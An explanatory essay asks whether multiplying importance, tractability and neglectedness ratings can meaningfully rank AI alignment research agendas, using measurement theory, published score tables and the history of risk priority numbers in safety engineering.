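# Can multiplied scores rank AI alignment research agendas?

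## What is being ranked, and what the scores look like

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what the people responsible for it intend, including in situations nobody foresaw during training. Researchers take many approaches. Some look inside neural networks for the computations behind a decision. Others try to delete dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Others assume that a model is already working against its operators and design checks that would let the operators use it anyway. Each of these is a research agenda, a line of research with shared aims or methods that a funder or researcher can choose to support.

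Nobody can support every AI alignment research agenda, so people rank them. They commonly rate each agenda on a few factors, such as how important the problem is and how easily money would advance it, then multiply the ratings and sort by the product. This product is the agenda's multiplicative score. Whether the resulting order reflects anything about the agendas depends on what kind of numbers the ratings are.

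Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual catalogue of the field, shows the range of agendas to be ranked. For many of them, it records who works on the agenda, who funds it, what critics object to and its "theory of change", meaning how the work is supposed to make AI safer. It sometimes estimates staff numbers too, with more than 500 full-time workers on iterative alignment (adjusting a model's behaviour by training on its outputs) and 10 to 50 on unlearning (deleting knowledge from a model). These figures are rough, since the compilers spent about two hours on each entry, but a tenfold gap is large enough to remain despite considerable error. The funders listed for unlearning include the foundations Coefficient Giving and MacArthur, the British and Canadian governments' AI safety institutes, and AI companies.

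Different users need different things from a ranking. A doctoral student needs one good topic, so only the first few entries matter. A foundation has to choose a funding cutoff, so the order in the middle of the list matters more to it than the order at the top. A government fund may also have to defend the list to applicants it rejected.

### The three factors

Importance is how much solving the problem would matter. Tractability is how much progress added effort would bring. Neglectedness is how little effort the problem now receives. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gave newcomers a practical reason to consider all three. Somebody else may well publish first on a very popular problem, and some problems that would be decisive if solved are infeasible.

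Multiplication suits this way of thinking because a problem that no amount of effort can improve should rank low, however important it is. If one factor is near zero, the product is near zero too, whereas adding the factors would still give the problem credit for its importance. A strict version of the idea defines each factor in units chosen so that the product is the good done per dollar. Most published ratings are looser.

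### Two tables of scores

Andrew Critch, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, published one of the earlier numerical tables in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020). He scored ten established areas out of 10 and called the scores entirely subjective. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), a long report published earlier, had related twenty-nine research directions to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad, but had not ranked them.

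| Area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect 2015 | Neglect 2020 | Neglect 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability (making people and institutions answer for their AI systems) | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability (making a system's reasoning intelligible) | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
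| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Side-effect minimisation | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations (theory of agents and their decisions) | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning (training agents that interact) | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Robustness to changed conditions | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning (inferring what people want) | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The rows are sorted here by helpfulness. Critch ordered them by social complexity, from one AI system to many people dealing with many systems. He gave no total, and the table has no column for tractability. "Helpfulness" is the effect that contributions to an area would have on existential safety once they are in use, including harmful uses. "Educational value" is what a researcher aiming at existential safety would learn from the area. "Neglect" compares the technical progress an area has made with the progress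 Critch thought it needed, so an area with many active researchers could still score high. The 2030 column is a forecast.

Some of these single digits summarise complicated judgements. Critch gave agent foundations a 3 for helpfulness, but wrote that while arbitrary contributions to the area might not help, ones aimed at real ethical problems could help enormously. He scored the neglect of human-robot interaction at 5, 4 and 3 for the three dates because he wanted most of the AI profession to move into it eventually. He said he would have given it 4, 3 and 2 for a reader looking for a small field in which to have a founder's influence. Neither set of scores is wrong, because they measure neglect in different senses. Critch did not multiply helpfulness by neglect, but doing so for 2020 gives human-robot interaction 24 with the first set, level with agent foundations, and 18 with the second,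 level with fairness and behind side-effect minimisation.

The second table comes from *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* (Woodside and Hendrycks, 2022), which rates twelve areas from one to three dots on each of the three factors and gives a sentence or two of reasons for most ratings. The digits below stand for the number of dots.

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Neglectedness |
|---|---|---|---|
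| Power-averseness (models that avoid gaining more power than they need) | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Honest AI (models that assert only what they hold true) | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Moral decision-making | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Value clarification (AI that does moral philosophy) | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Cooperative AI | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Anomaly detection (flagging unfamiliar hazards) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Trojans (hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
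| Adversarial robustness (withstanding inputs that an attacker designs) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Transparency (understanding a model's inner workings) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Machine learning for cyberdefence | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Machine learning for political leaders' decisions | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Interpretable uncertainty (confidence estimates that people can rely on) | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Woodside and Hendrycks did not combine the dots either. They thought some areas were more promising than others but declined to argue for a single best one, because they wanted to encourage diversification. The idea of multiplying was already available. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which has an earlier table of the same kind, treats risk in a footnote as the product of how common a hazard is, how exposed people are to it and how much harm it does. It gives no such formula for the three factors in its table. The paper describes the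 table as a rough sketch and warns that if the whole community followed it, the neglected problems would soon be crowded.

Multiplying the scores in each of the twelve rows anyway gives a four-way tie at 18 (power-averseness, honest AI, moral decision-making, cyberdefence) and puts transparency last, at 3. Yet in Critch's table, interpretability, which is very nearly the same field, ranks second of ten, at 48, when helpfulness is multiplied by 2020 neglect. Critch, Woodside and Hendrycks agree that the work matters. They disagree about neglect, since Critch saw too little progress while Woodside and Hendrycks saw a large, well-funded community. Woodside and Hendrycks also scored tractability, which Critch did not, and they harshly criticised the field for missing goals it had set itself. So much of the disagreement in rank comes from which columns the authors chose and what they meant by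 the headings.

Both tables are history now. A neglectedness rating describes a field at a date, and these dates are 2020 and 2022.

### Priorities without a ranking

Many documents with "priorities" in the title contain no ratings. For example, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) built *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* around a conference in April 2025 with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. A planning committee of eight drafted it, the participants commented over several rounds, and the final text collects points of broad agreement. It sorts research by kind of work, not by merit, into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. It also highlights topics where rivals have reason to share results, much as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on safety information. This is useful to know, but it doesn't help a funder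 who can afford only two topics out of ten choose between them.

*The Science of Trustworthy AI*, the 2026 agenda of the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, lists "prioritized questions" but does not rate them or rank them against each other. The questions fall into three sections: characterising and forecasting misalignment, measurements and interventions that generalise, and oversight of systems that outperform their overseers or interact with one another. Schmidt Sciences uses the list to show applicants what is in scope, but says it is not exhaustive and welcomes other proposals that serve a section's aim. Reviewers presumably make comparisons later, when they have actual proposals to consider.

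A list like this is a weaker claim than a ranking. The authors only need to believe that a topic deserves work to include it. To rank one topic above another, they have to compare them, and if they do this by multiplying scores, the scores must be numbers that can meaningfully be multiplied.

### What kind of number is a rating?

Measurement theorists classify scales by which changes to the numbers keep all the information intact. They call these changes admissible transformations.

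The Mohs scale of mineral hardness is an ordinal scale, which means its numbers give only an order. Talc is 1, calcite 3, fluorite 4, corundum 9 and diamond 10, and a mineral with a higher number scratches one with a lower number. Diamond is one step above corundum and fluorite is one step above calcite, but the difference in actual hardness is far bigger between diamond and corundum. A geologist could relabel the ten minerals 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on up to 100 and lose no information, because minerals with higher numbers would still scratch those with lower ones. The admissible transformations of an ordinal scale are all the strictly increasing functions, those that give a larger number to whatever had a larger number before.

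An interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, also allows differences to be compared, but its zero is arbitrary. The rise from 10 to 20 degrees equals the rise from 20 to 30, and it still does in Fahrenheit, where the three readings are 50, 68 and 86. Ratios change, because each scale puts its zero at a point somebody picked for convenience. Twenty is twice ten, but 68 is not twice 50. The admissible transformations have the form *y* = *ax* + *b* with *a* greater than zero. For Celsius to Fahrenheit, *a* is 1.8 and *b* is 32.

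Length has a natural zero, so only the unit is arbitrary, and the admissible transformations narrow to *y* = *ax*, again with *a* greater than zero. A six-metre plank is twice as long as a three-metre plank, whether they are measured in metres, feet or inches. Length is therefore measured on a ratio scale, the only one of the three on which "twice as much" is meaningful.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* rates importance and tractability on ordinal scales, meaning that the ratings are ordered categories. It defines every dot in writing, which makes its table unusually easy to judge. One dot for importance means that progress reduces the risk of catastrophes, two that it directly reduces the risk of potential permanent catastrophes, and three that it directly reduces the risk of more plausible permanent catastrophes. The first step changes the kind of disaster and the second changes how likely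 it is, and nothing in the definitions makes those steps equal. The tractability levels run from work that probably would not pay off yet, through steady progress, to easy gains.

Critch's scores out of 10 are harder to classify. He described neglect as a function of progress and need, but didn't say which function. Neglect might be a ratio scale, since an area that has made all the progress it needs would be a natural zero. If a 4 meant that 40 per cent of the needed progress was still missing, an 8 would mean twice as much was missing. But a subjective 8 may mean only "clearly worse than a 6". He gave even less of a definition for helpfulness.

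### Three invented agendas

The following example and its ratings are invented. A foundation officer compares three agendas by rating each factor from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest), the same range a 2025 expert survey of 105 research areas used for importance and tractability. She then multiplies each agenda's ratings together.

| Agenda | Importance | Tractability | Neglectedness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
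| A | 5 | 2 | 5 | 50 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 4 | 48 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 3 | 45 |

Agenda A addresses an important problem that few people work on and where extra effort achieves little. C is nearly the opposite, and B falls between them on every factor. No agenda scores at least as well as another on every factor, so the officer cannot rank them by comparing the factors one at a time. When she multiplies the scores, A comes first, B second and C third, with five points between A and C.

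Suppose all nine of her ratings are correct, including A's place in the top box for importance and the second-lowest for tractability. She still multiplied the numbers beside the boxes, and somebody chose those numbers when they designed the form. A's first place may therefore depend on that choice and not only on A.

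## Which scales allow multiplication

The foundation officer can find out whether A's first place depends on how the form numbers its boxes by recoding them. She leaves every tick where it is and changes only the numbers, so that higher boxes still get higher numbers. For example, the designer might have numbered the boxes 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, or kept 1 to 5 for importance and neglectedness but given the top tractability box a 10, thinking that problems in that box can be solved very quickly.

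| Numbers beside the boxes | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on every factor | 5 × 2 × 5 = 50 | 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 | 3 × 5 × 3 = 45 | A |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 on every factor | 4 × 1 × 4 = 16 | 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 | 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 | B |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 on tractability, 1 to 5 on the others | 5 × 2 × 5 = 50 | 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 | 3 × 10 × 3 = 90 | C |

Each agenda comes first once, and the officer has not changed her mind about any of them.

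The size of a lead, like the order, can also change with the numbers chosen for the grades. Marichal (2009), in *Aggregation functions for decision making*, gives the example of cities that grade their air from 1 (unhealthy) to 5 (excellent), and points out that 1, 7, 8, 15 and 23 would work just as well. With those numbers, the scores on the officer's form are 3,703 for A, 1,800 for B and 1,472 for C. A is first again, but its lead over B has grown from 4 per cent to more than 100 per cent.

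Some of these codings may be silly, but she would have to argue that from what the boxes mean, because their order alone is no reason to prefer one coding to another.

### The test of meaningfulness

Measurement theorists have a general test for conclusions of this kind. *Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) calls a numerical statement meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every admissible transformation of the scales in it. *Meaningful, useful and legitimate information in the use of index numbers* (Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs, 2025) restates the test and notes that when a statement involves several scales, each may change independently of the others, so lengths can be converted from metres to feet while masses stay in kilograms.

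A meaningful statement can still be false. Roberts and colleagues give the example "my weight is 1000 times what it was a year ago", which counts as meaningful because it is false in both kilograms and pounds.

One shows that a statement is meaningful by applying the admissible transformations to all the numbers in it and reducing the result to the original statement. A single counterexample is enough to show that a statement is not meaningful.

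The test applies to whole statements, and a common rule of thumb wrongly applies it to operations such as adding and multiplying. Suppes and Zinnes show that on an interval scale it is meaningful to say that January's average maximum temperature exceeded February's, although computing an average involves adding temperatures. It is not meaningful to say that two days' maximum temperatures add up to more than a third day's. So whether the officer may multiply the ratings depends on what she will conclude from the product. She wants to conclude that the product for A exceeds the product for B.

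### Ratio scales pass

Write *I*, *T* and *N* for importance, tractability and neglectedness, with a subscript for the agenda. Her statement is

*I*ₐ*T*ₐ*N*ₐ > *I*ᵦ*T*ᵦ*N*ᵦ

where the subscripts α and β are simply A and B. Suppose that each factor is on a ratio scale with a unit of its own. A change of units multiplies every importance by some positive number *r*, every tractability by *s* and every neglectedness by *t*. The statement becomes

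*rst* × *I*ₐ*T*ₐ*N*ₐ > *rst* × *I*ᵦ*T*ᵦ*N*ᵦ

and dividing both sides by *rst* gives back the original. The comparison is therefore meaningful, and nobody has to find a common unit for importance and tractability first.

"A's product is twice B's" is also meaningful, by the same cancellation. "A's product is above 40" is meaningful only if someone states the units, which matters to a funder with a fixed cutoff. Roberts and colleagues make the same point about the body mass index, which is weight divided by height squared. The choice of units doesn't affect whether one person's index is higher than another's, but it does affect whether someone's index is at least 30, the usual threshold for obesity.

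Sums behave differently, because the constants in *rI* + *sT* + *tN* cancel only if they are all equal. Welsch's *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices* illustrates this with Dutch pollution figures for 1980 and 1985. Acidification fell from 210 to 200 kilograms of sulphur dioxide per hectare, while eutrophication, the over-fertilising of soil and water, rose from 306 to 310 kilotons of phosphorus. The average of the two numbers fell from 258 to 255, so pollution seems to have eased. But ten kilotons of nitrogen do about as much damage as one of phosphorus, so a statistician could also report eutrophication as 3,060 and 3,100 kilotons of nitrogen. The average then rises from 1,635 to 1,650, whereas the product of the two numbers falls with either unit.

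### Interval scales fail

On an interval scale the zero can move as well. Two factors are enough to show what goes wrong. Let *x* and *y* be the ratings, and let somebody add *a* to every *x* and *b* to every *y*. The difference between the two products was *x*ₐ*y*ₐ − *x*ᵦ*y*ᵦ. It is now

(*x*ₐ*y*ₐ − *x*ᵦ*y*ᵦ) + *b*(*x*ₐ − *x*ᵦ) + *a*(*y*ₐ − *y*ᵦ).

The last two terms depend on *a* and *b*, which are arbitrary, and they can outweigh the first. The 0-to-4 form, for example, subtracts 1 from every rating. This preserves the order of the boxes and the equal steps between them, but it changes scores of 50 and 48 to 16 and 18, which reverses their ranking.

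The position of the zero also determines how much a bad rating lowers an agenda's score. On the 0-to-4 form, a single bottom rating makes the score zero whatever the other ratings are, whereas on the 1-to-5 form it leaves a fifth of the score that a top rating would have given. The usual reason for multiplying is that hopeless problems should rank low, which requires a zero that means no progress at all. The lowest tractability level in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, for work that probably would not produce useful results yet, may be well above that.

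If the value of an outcome is measured on an interval scale, the difference in value between two outcomes is on a ratio scale, because subtraction cancels the arbitrary zero. A product can therefore include how much better things would be with a problem solved than unsolved, even though it cannot include how good things would be.

Multiplying scores requires a true zero on every factor, while adding them requires a common unit across the factors instead. Moving a factor's zero changes every agenda's total by the same amount, so the order of the totals stays the same. For example, the officer's ratings add up to 12, 11 and 11 on the 1-to-5 form and to 9, 8 and 8 on the 0-to-4 form. Changing one factor's unit, however, can change that order.

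Measuring only one factor on a ratio scale is not enough. Welsch reports that no index can meaningfully combine a factor on an interval scale with one on an independent ratio scale, as some water-quality indices try to do with temperature and pollutant loads. A funder could run into this problem by taking neglectedness from a headcount and importance from a rating form. If one agenda has an importance of 5 and 40 full-time researchers, and another has an importance of 2 and 15 researchers, importance divided by headcount is 0.125 for the larger field and 0.133 for the smaller, so the smaller ranks higher. On a form that runs from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the same ratings become 4 and 1. The results are then 0.100 and 0.067, and the larger field ranks higher even though the headcounts are unchanged.

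### With ordinal ratings, only dominance settles the order

Every change that an interval scale permits also preserves order, so the comparison of products fails for ordinal scales too. The third coding in the officer's table shows that recoding a single factor is enough to make the comparison fail.

One agenda dominates another if it is at least as good on all three factors and better on at least one. The dominant agenda has the higher product under any recoding into positive numbers that preserves the order of the scores, because each of its numbers is at least as high as the other agenda's and at least one is higher.

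When neither agenda dominates the other, multiplied scores can rank them either way. Suppose A is better than B on importance and B is better than A on tractability. Assigning large enough numbers to the tractability boxes from B's upwards makes B win, and doing the same to the importance boxes from A's upwards makes A win. Both recodings keep the boxes in order, so the ratings alone don't determine which agenda ranks higher. All three of the officer's agendas are in this position.

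The numbers have to be positive because a zero can make two agendas tie even when one dominates the other. On the 0-to-4 form, two agendas in the bottom box for tractability both get a product of 0, even if one is far more important.

Dominance can still be worth checking. The twelve areas that Woodside and Hendrycks rated with dots form 66 pairs. In 37 of these, one area dominates the other, and in 5 the two areas have identical dots. In the remaining 24, the order of the products depends on how the dots are coded as numbers. Honest AI, power-averseness and moral decision-making all have dots of 3, 2 and 3. They dominate eight of the other nine areas, so anyone who accepts the dots can rank those eight lower without arithmetic.

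The exception is cyberdefence, with 2, 3 and 3. It ties with the leading three at 18 only because of how the dots are converted to numbers. If three dots for importance counted as 4, honest AI would lead cyberdefence by 24 to 18. If three dots for tractability counted as 4 instead, cyberdefence would lead honest AI by the same margin. Transparency's last place also depends on the conversion. If three dots for importance counted as 5, it would overtake interpretable uncertainty by 5 to 4.

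Switching to another formula does not solve the problem. *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale* (Marichal and Mesiar, 2009) shows that when each factor has its own ordinal scale, a continuous formula that combines the factors into one number can keep the results in the same order under every separate recoding only if it depends on a single factor or gives everything the same score. Economists call a rule that depends on a single factor dictatorial. Sorting by importance and using tractability only to break ties also gives an order that recoding does not change. The theorem does not cover this method because no formula that yields a single number can reproduce such an order on continuous scales. But the method requires the funder to choose a slightly more important problem over a less important one, even if the more important problem is hopeless.

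Averages of ordinal ratings can also change order when the scale is relabeled. Marichal and Mesiar note that the mean of 3 and 5 is lower than the mean of 1 and 8, but if 1, 3, 5 and 8 are relabeled 1, 4, 7 and 8, the first mean becomes higher. Anyone who averages several raters' answers faces this problem before multiplying anything, and safety engineers face it whenever they compare risk priority numbers, which are products of three ordinal ratings.

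### Why true zeros lead to a product of powers

Suppose a funder can measure three positive factors, each on a ratio scale with its own unit. Multiplying the factors is then permissible, and almost no other way of combining them is permissible.

Aczel and Roberts (1989), in *On the possible merging functions*, looked for all the formulas that could merge several numerical judgements into one, given the type of scale behind each judgement and further conditions such as symmetry (swapping the inputs changes nothing) and agreement (if every input is 7, the output is 7). In many cases the arithmetic mean was the only formula left, and in even more cases it was the geometric mean. The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product, so it ranks agendas in the same order as the product does.

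*Determining merged relative scores* (1990) contains a version that needs neither symmetry nor agreement. Take any continuous rule that gives each set of positive numbers a positive score, and require the order of the scores to survive every separate change of units. The rule must then have the form

score = *h*(*I*ᵃ × *T*ᵇ × *N*ᶜ)

where *a*, *b* and *c* are constants and *h* is a continuous function that always rises or always falls. When *h* rises, it only relabels the results, so the ranking comes from the product of powers inside the brackets.

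The reason is easiest to see if each agenda is plotted as a point with coordinates log *I*, log *T* and log *N*. Changing the unit of importance multiplies every *I* by a constant *r*, which adds log *r* to the first coordinate of every point. An order that stays the same under all changes of units must therefore stay the same when all the points slide together, by any distance in any direction. If a step leads from one point to an equally good one, then repeating the step leads to another equally good point, and by continuity so does any fraction of the step. Sets of equally good points are therefore flat and parallel, except under the trivial rule that ranks everything equal. A weighted sum *a* log *I* + *b* log *T* + *c* log *N* produces flat, parallel sets, and undoing the logarithms turns it into a product of powers. The trivial rule is the case where *a*, *b* and *c* are all zero.

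Ebert and Welsch (2004), in *Meaningful environmental indices*, worked on the same problem for pollution. They wanted an index that gives the same ranking whatever units are used. Welsch reports that the geometric mean does this for masses of different pollutants, which are on independent ratio scales. If a better rating on any factor must always improve the score, the constants in the exponents must be positive.

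### What the theorem leaves open

Measurement theory does not determine which exponents to use. Roberts and colleagues remark that comparisons of the body mass index would be just as meaningful if height were cubed instead of squared, or raised to the power of 500. The choice to square height has to be justified by how bodies grow and what the index predicts about disease.

Even if the officer's ratings were on ratio scales, the exponents could matter as much as the coding did. With every exponent at 1, A scores 50, B 48 and C 45. Squaring tractability reverses the order, giving 100 for A, 144 for B and 225 for C. A milder change, replacing neglectedness with its square root, also reverses it, giving about 22.4, 24 and 26. The officer might make that change if she thinks each increase in neglectedness matters less than the last.

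An ordinary product gives all three scores the same exponent, which is easy to overlook because the formula shows no weights. Welsch warns that people sometimes leave out weights for lack of information, and that this amounts to using equal ones. Requiring symmetry would force the exponents to be equal, but that requirement needs its own justification. Marichal considers symmetry appropriate for combining the opinions of anonymous experts or criteria of equal importance. Swapping two anonymous raters' scores should change nothing, but it is much less obvious that an agenda should keep its rank if its importance and tractability scores are swapped.

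A funder who gives the factors equal exponents also assumes that doubling one factor cancels halving another, whatever their starting values. This is necessarily true if the factors are defined so that their product equals the good done per dollar. Otherwise it may still be true, but it needs a supporting argument.

### Getting the numbers from choices between whole agendas

Conjoint measurement reverses the order used so far, in which the ratings came before the verdict on whole agendas. The officer first compares whole agendas, some of them hypothetical, and an analyst then looks for numbers to assign to the boxes so that their products, or sums, reproduce her choices. According to *Unique finite conjoint measurement*, Debreu introduced the additive version in 1960 and Luce and Tukey in 1964.

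Luce (1965) explains the idea with an example. Suppose a physicist can tell which of two moving objects has more kinetic energy but has no formula for it. If the comparisons are orderly enough, the physicist can assign a number to each mass and each velocity so that the object with more energy has the larger sum. Taking exponentials turns the sums into products. This gives scales for mass, velocity and energy together, without laying anything end to end as one does when measuring length. *Measurement* (Narens and Luce, 1986) also gives the examples of momentum, which depends on mass and velocity, and loudness, which depends on a sound's intensity and frequency.

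"Orderly enough" means that the officer can compare any two agendas, and that if she prefers one to a second and the second to a third, she also prefers the first to the third. Her preferences must also satisfy a cancellation condition. In its simplest form, which Bouyssou and Pirlot (2002) state, her preference between two agendas that differ on only one factor must not depend on the levels they share on the other factors. An officer can break this condition for good reasons. She may prefer neglected topics when they are tractable, because early entrants make the easy discoveries, but prefer crowded topics when they are hard, because newcomers then have somebody to learn from. No score that always rises with neglectedness can fit those choices.

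Simple cancellation is not enough for a product. For a finite or countable set of agendas, it guarantees only that some increasing rule fits. A product has to meet tougher conditions, and the best known of these, double cancellation, is easiest to follow with neglectedness held equal throughout. Suppose that the officer makes two judgements:

- importance 5 with tractability 2 is at least as good as importance 4 with tractability 3;
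- importance 4 with tractability 1 is at least as good as importance 3 with tractability 2.

She must then also judge importance 5 with tractability 1 to be at least as good as importance 3 with tractability 3. Let *f* be the number beside an importance box and *g* the number beside a tractability box, all positive. For the product to match her judgements, we need *f*(5)*g*(2) ≥ *f*(4)*g*(3) and *f*(4)*g*(1) ≥ *f*(3)*g*(2). If we multiply the left sides together and the right sides together, *f*(4) and *g*(2) cancel, leaving *f*(5)*g*(1) ≥ *f*(3)*g*(3). If she instead judges importance 3 with tractability 3 to be better, no coding of the boxes makes the product agree with all her judgements.

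Her ranking of A, B and C alone would test nothing, because whichever one she ranked first, some recoding would make it win. A form with three factors and five boxes for each allows 125 different agendas, and she would have to compare a fair number of these before consistency meant much. Even then, more than one set of numbers can fit a finite set of comparisons, which is why *Unique finite conjoint measurement* examines when the numbers are unique.

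If she passes, she can justify multiplying, but only the numbers derived from her choices. It would be a coincidence if those were 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. They also describe her preferences, which can be perfectly consistent even if she is wrong about which research will work.

### Sums, products and powers

Choices of this kind cannot show whether the right rule is a sum or a product. The logarithm of *I* × *T* × *N* is log *I* + log *T* + log *N*, and logarithms keep the order, so every product that fits has a sum that fits equally well. Luce and Narens (1983) call the additive form equally satisfactory and note that physicists use products by convention. But adding the raw ratings, rather than their logarithms, can give a different order from multiplying them. Ratings of 1, 5 and 5 have a higher sum than 3, 3 and 4 (11 against 10) but a lower product (25 against 36).

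A product representation gives numbers on a log-interval scale, so called because their logarithms form an interval scale. Luce and Narens describe how two such representations of the same comparisons can differ by a positive factor *a* and a positive power γ, so the admissible transformations are *y* = *ax*ᵞ.

On scales where scores can be raised to any positive power, products give a consistent ranking only if every factor is raised to the same power. Kinetic energy, for example, is half of mass times velocity squared. Taking the square root of every factor changes the numbers but not their order. Changing only the power of velocity, from 2 to 1, can change the order. An object with mass 1 and velocity 3 has more kinetic energy than one with mass 4 and velocity 1 (4.5 versus 2), but less momentum, which is mass times velocity (3 versus 4).

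In conjoint measurement the factors do share one power, because all the numbers come from the same set of choices. If the officer scaled importance and tractability in separate exercises, each on its own log-interval scale, the powers could differ. She might consistently distort the tractability ratios, so that what she records as twice as tractable is really four times as tractable. To correct this, she would have to square the tractability column, which would put C first. Separate log-interval scales therefore fail the test, even though each has its zero in the right place.

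### Is the test too strict?

According to Roberts and colleagues, the psychologist Joel Michell objects to the word "meaningless" because he thinks it encourages people to disregard statements they should sometimes attend to. In *On Measurement Scales*, Larroulet Philippi (2021) agrees with Michell that the real issue is which inferences are valid. This framing is better, because "50 is greater than 48" has a clear meaning and is true. But the officer can't infer from it that A is the better agenda, because equally faithful records of her ratings support the opposite inference.

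Marchant goes further in *Meaningless but useful information*, arguing that a statement is useful if it comes with enough information for everyone to agree on whether it is true. "Today's temperature in Paris is 1.5 times that in Brussels" fails the strict test, but anybody can check it once "in degrees Celsius" is added. Marchant says all his colleagues in a psychology department at Ghent University routinely add and average ordinal scores. One of his examples is a survey question on whether Greek food is the best, answered from 1 to 5. If agreement falls roughly in a straight line with distance from Greece, the owner of a restaurant chain can use that line to choose locations, even if the scale is only ordinal.

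By this standard, "A scores 50 and B scores 48 on the 1-to-5 form" is useful too, because colleagues can check the officer's arithmetic and compare this year's scores with last year's on the same form. But the restaurant owner can open a branch and see whether people come. Funders would have similar reason to trust a multiplicative score if they had fixed a coding in advance and found that high-scoring agendas later did better. Without such a record, stating the scale lets readers check the sentence but doesn't help them choose between A and B. Marchant allows that meaningful statements and merely useful ones may differ in epistemological status.

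Larroulet Philippi disputes the assumption that a scale that orders things correctly but has unequal steps must be merely ordinal. A researcher may know that the steps differ and also know that none is three or more times as long as another. Recodings that violate this limit are then not as legitimate as the rest. In terms of degrees of belief, he argues, a strict ban on learning anything from averages of ordinal scores makes sense only for someone who is certain that the steps are wildly unequal, and hardly anyone can be certain of that. Even the Mohs hardness scale fits the ordinal category badly. Mohs believed that its steps, apart from the last, were not very different, and later work largely supported him.

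Suppes and Zinnes had already allowed for approximate interval scales. In their example, a rater can only say which of two differences is larger. If three objects are scored 1, 1.5 and 3, any number above 2 could replace the 3 without changing which difference is larger. With twenty or more objects and no extreme gaps, the comparisons restrict each number to a narrow range.

This defence is convincing for averages but weaker for products. A limit on how unequal the steps can be would rule out the coding 1, 2, 3, 4, 10, whose last step is six times as long as the others, but not 0 to 4, whose steps are all equal. To multiply scores, the officer also has to know roughly where the true zero lies. Suppose that the steps are equal and that the bottom box lies *h* steps above the true zero on every factor. A's product is then (*h* + 4)²(*h* + 1) and B's is (*h* + 3)²(*h* + 2). The difference is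 *h*² + 3*h* − 2, which is positive when *h* is greater than about 0.56. So A beats B if the bottom box is more than about half a step above the true zero, and the officer may well have a view on whether it is.

The steps must also be very nearly equal, because the lead is so small. If the third tractability box should be coded as 3.2 instead of 3, B has 51.2 and overtakes A. A lead of 50 to 10 could hold even if the coding were quite uncertain. When no meaningful index exists, Welsch suggests computing many indices with different scalings and formulas and reporting how often each verdict results. The officer could do this with every coding she considers possible, and she would have to report that the order of A and B is undecided.

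## How multiplied ratings have failed in safety engineering

Safety engineers have multiplied ratings like the officer's for decades, so a funder can learn from what went wrong. In their method, failure mode and effects analysis, a team first lists the ways a product or process could fail, with the causes and effects of each failure. SAE International, which writes standards for vehicle engineers, dates the method's use in the car industry to the late 1960s.

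The team rates every failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how likely it is) and detectability (10 means that nobody could detect the problem in advance). The product of the three ratings is the failure's risk priority number, which ranges from 1 to 1,000. The team normally works on the failures with the highest numbers first.

### Unlike problems with the same number

In *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, the statistician Wheeler (2011) pointed out that the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings give only 120 distinct products, some shared by as many as 24 combinations. Fifteen combinations give 360. One is a hazardous failure that occurs without warning in about one vehicle in three and that engineers have a moderately high chance of catching at the design stage (10 × 9 × 4). Another is an equally common flaw in fit and finish that they cannot catch at that stage (4 × 9 × 10).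 A score of 360 is also higher than the scores of 862 of the combinations, though 360 out of 1,000 may not sound urgent.

Bowles made similar criticisms earlier, in *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005), and Shebl, Franklin and Barber report his figures in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (2012). About 88 per cent of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 cannot occur as scores, and the gaps widen towards the top, where the three highest possible scores are 1,000, 900 and 810. The effect of one extra point also varies. A failure rated 3 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 8 for detectability scores 192, and so does one rated 8, 3 and 8. One more point of severity raises the first score to 256 but the second only to 216.

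This uneven sensitivity would be correct if the ratings were on ratio scales, because going from 3 to 4 would then mean a third more severity and going from 8 to 9 only an eighth more. But nobody has shown that a severity of 4 is a third worse than a severity of 3.

Occurrence ratings are not proportional to the probability of failure. A traditional table gives a 4 to a failure that affects one item in 2,000 and an 8 to one that affects one in 8, so doubling the rating means a 250-fold increase in probability. Ratings like these behave more like logarithms, and adding the logarithms of quantities is equivalent to multiplying the quantities. *A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers* (Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi, 2019) reports that the 2018 edition of the international standard IEC 60812 offers a sum of the three ratings for this situation.

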